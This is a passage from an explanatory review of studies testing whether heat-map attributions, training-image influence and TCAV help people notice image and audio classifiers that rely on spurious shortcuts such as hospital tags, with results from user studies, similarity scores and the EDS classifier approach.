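They then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling a dog-breed classifier. Participants saw photographs with the model's predicted breeds and heat maps, and rated how likely they were to recommend the model on a scale from 1 to 5. Participants firmly rejected models with wrong labels or random weights, but mostly because the predicted breeds were wrong.

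Participants had more trouble with the background fault. With the gradient and SmoothGrad, the median rating was 2, compared with 4 for a sound model. With Integrated Gradients, it was 3 for both models. Most participants noticed that the heat maps highlighted an unexpected part of the image, but some of them still recommended the model.

It made sense to rely on the labels, since a wrong breed label is clear evidence of a fault. But the study had no group without heat maps, so it can't show how much the heat maps added. Attributions matter most when the predictions look right but the model reached them by a shortcut.

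### Shortcuts nobody is looking for

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied such shortcuts, or spurious signals, which predict the label in the training data but have no meaningful connection with the task. The researchers added a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background to the images of one class. The images were hand X-rays sorted by the patient's age group, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

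To confirm that a model had learned the shortcut, they calculated

spurious score = share of other images that the model moves to the marked class when the signal is added

where "other images" are those that the model had not already put in that class. They called a model faulty if its score was above 0.85, and sound if its score was below 0.1 for every signal and every class.

They compared heat maps using SSIM, the image similarity measure from the random-weight tests. The table shows the results for hand X-rays with the hospital tag.

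| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal: faulty model's map of a tagged image, against a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Unknown signal: faulty and sound models' maps of the same untagged image | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| False alarm: sound model's map of a tagged image, against a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

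A high value is good in the first row and bad in the other two. The first row shows that a developer can use attributions to confirm a suspicion about a visible tag by looking at images that contain it. The results for stripes were similar. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even when the researchers knew to look for it.

The second row represents a developer who doesn't know about the tag and sees only images without it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods give no warning in this situation. That is convincing for Guided Backpropagation, whose maps were very similar for faulty and sound models. For the other three methods, the values are between 0.35 and 0.39, which is weak similarity on the paper's scale, so the maps did differ. The experiment doesn't compare two sound models trained separately. Their maps might differ just as much, in which case the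 difference would not be evidence of the fault. A developer with only one model also has no sound copy to compare it with.

#### False alarms on sound models

The last row shows that a heat map can highlight a tag even if the model doesn't rely on it. For the gradient on dog photographs, the sound model's maps (0.76) were slightly more similar to the map of the tag than the faulty model's maps (0.71). A developer who saw the tag highlighted could discard a sound model.

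Some of these alarms may be partly correct. A model counts as sound if the tag rarely moves an image to the marked class, but the tag could still change its output slightly. *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) reports a similar case in speech, where attributions located a cough that one model had learned to use as a shortcut but also gave the cough some importance in a model trained on clean recordings. The researchers thought this reasonable, because the second model had probably heard few coughs and its scores may have responded to the unfamiliar sound. Before rejecting a model, a developer should add or remove the suspected signal and measure how often the decision changes.

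#### The test with users

Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. They told one group about possible spurious signals but not the other. Participants rated whether a dog-breed classifier should be deployed, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Sound model, uninformed | Sound model, informed | Faulty model, uninformed | Faulty model, informed |
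|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

TCAV measures how much a model depends on concepts the user names, such as "hospital tag". It was the only method that led participants to reject the faulty model, and then only when they knew what to look for.

SmoothGrad heat maps made uninformed participants more doubtful of the faulty model. Their median rating of it fell from 4 to 3, a significant difference, while their median rating of the sound model stayed at 4. Even so, a rating of 3 would not necessarily stop anyone from deploying the faulty model.

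### Information that people may not see

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied that explanations can contain plenty of evidence about unknown shortcuts. They objected that the similarity scores are hard to interpret. In an artificial test, heat maps of pure noise scored 0.965 against the right answer, where a perfect score is 1. Adebayo and colleagues had measured a similarity of less than 0.001 between two noise images, so such scores depend on details of the calculation.

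Cardozo and colleagues replaced the human user with a trained classifier. For each artefact, they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 sound models that didn't. They trained the classifier to distinguish the two groups using explanations from 70 models in each, then tested it on the remaining 30. The EDS is the classifier's accuracy on these unseen models, so 0.5 is chance. Training many sound models also provides the comparison missing from the earlier experiment, because the classifier has to find differences between the groups that are larger than those among sound models.

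The artefacts were a small square, a stripe, and noise over the whole image. With Integrated Gradients, the classifier was 72% to 83% accurate on images of simple flat shapes and at least 98% accurate on images of coloured 3D shapes. It was about as accurate on 3D-shape images that lacked the artefact and did not belong to the class associated with it. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in the heat maps for those images that would warn a person.

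The two papers are compatible because Adebayo and colleagues tested whether people notice a shortcut without knowing what it is, while Cardozo and colleagues tested whether the explanations contain any trace of it. Their classifier was also trained on labelled examples of models with exactly the same artefact, and a real user wouldn't have those examples. The artefact was unknown only in the sense that nobody had described it. The experiment doesn't show that the classifier would recognise a new kind of shortcut, or that the result extends from simple shapes to X-rays.

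Software could still help people use this information by turning it into something they can recognise. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) looks for sounds that recur across many explanations and describes them. The method clearly identified three of four planted shortcuts that the models had learned, but described the fourth, the sound of wind, only as a continuous sound. It produced no false alarms on models without shortcuts. The next step would be to test whether developers who see these descriptions make better decisions.

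### Interpreting failure and success

When an explanation doesn't help, the way it is displayed may be the cause. Seven radiologists in *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025) complained of vague highlights and misaligned colour scales. A designer can correct a colour scale without changing the attribution method, but vague highlights may come from the method itself. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, radiographers and students viewed X-rays on their own devices, one image at a time, which may have contributed to their unexpectedly low accuracy. Chanda and colleagues' earlier study found no significant benefit when dermatologists saw every explanation, including doubtful ones. In the later version, they saw only the most confident explanation, but the classifier was also more accurate and participants had fewer tasks.

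How much users already know can also hide the benefit of an explanation. People who recognise dog breeds don't need a heat map to see that a label is wrong, while people who know nothing about X-rays may not realise that a highlighted tag is a problem. The evidence on whether experience affects the benefit is mixed. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* cites a study in which less experienced clinicians benefited most, but Chanda and colleagues found no link between years of experience and improvement.

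Some tasks leave little or no room for explanations to improve people's performance. Guo and colleagues reanalysed a study in which people judged whether product reviews were positive. Explanations changed their accuracy by between −2 and +1 percentage points. Even explanations written by experts made no difference, so this task couldn't have shown the value of a good attribution method. The explanations contained almost no useful information beyond what people's decisions already reflected. Guo and colleagues recommend first testing people without explanations to find out where they need help.

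They also prove that an explanation calculated from the features and the prediction can't help an ideal decision-maker who already has both and knows how they relate to the outcome. Such an explanation can help real people only because they don't use all the information in front of them. The proof doesn't cover a developer deciding whether an unfamiliar model is faulty, since two models can give the same prediction for the same input but have different attributions.

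An explanation can improve users' decisions without describing the model, so a successful study does not establish that the explanation is accurate. Random highlights improved decisions in the hotel review study. In the melanoma study, dermatologists agreed with the AI in 85.5% of the eye-tracked cases when they saw only its diagnosis and in 87.4% when they also saw the explanation. The classifier was 86.5% accurate on the test set from which the study's images came, better than the dermatologists' average. Greater agreement could therefore have raised their accuracy even if the explanations were wrong about how the classifier worked.

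The classifier also produced its diagnosis and the visual characteristics through separate outputs, so a characteristic in the explanation may not have influenced the diagnosis. It could still have helped a dermatologist notice something important in the image. To find out whether users benefit from knowing how the model works, researchers could give some of them explanations from a different model that makes the same predictions. If those users decide as well as the others, the benefit doesn't depend on the explanations being faithful to the model they are using.
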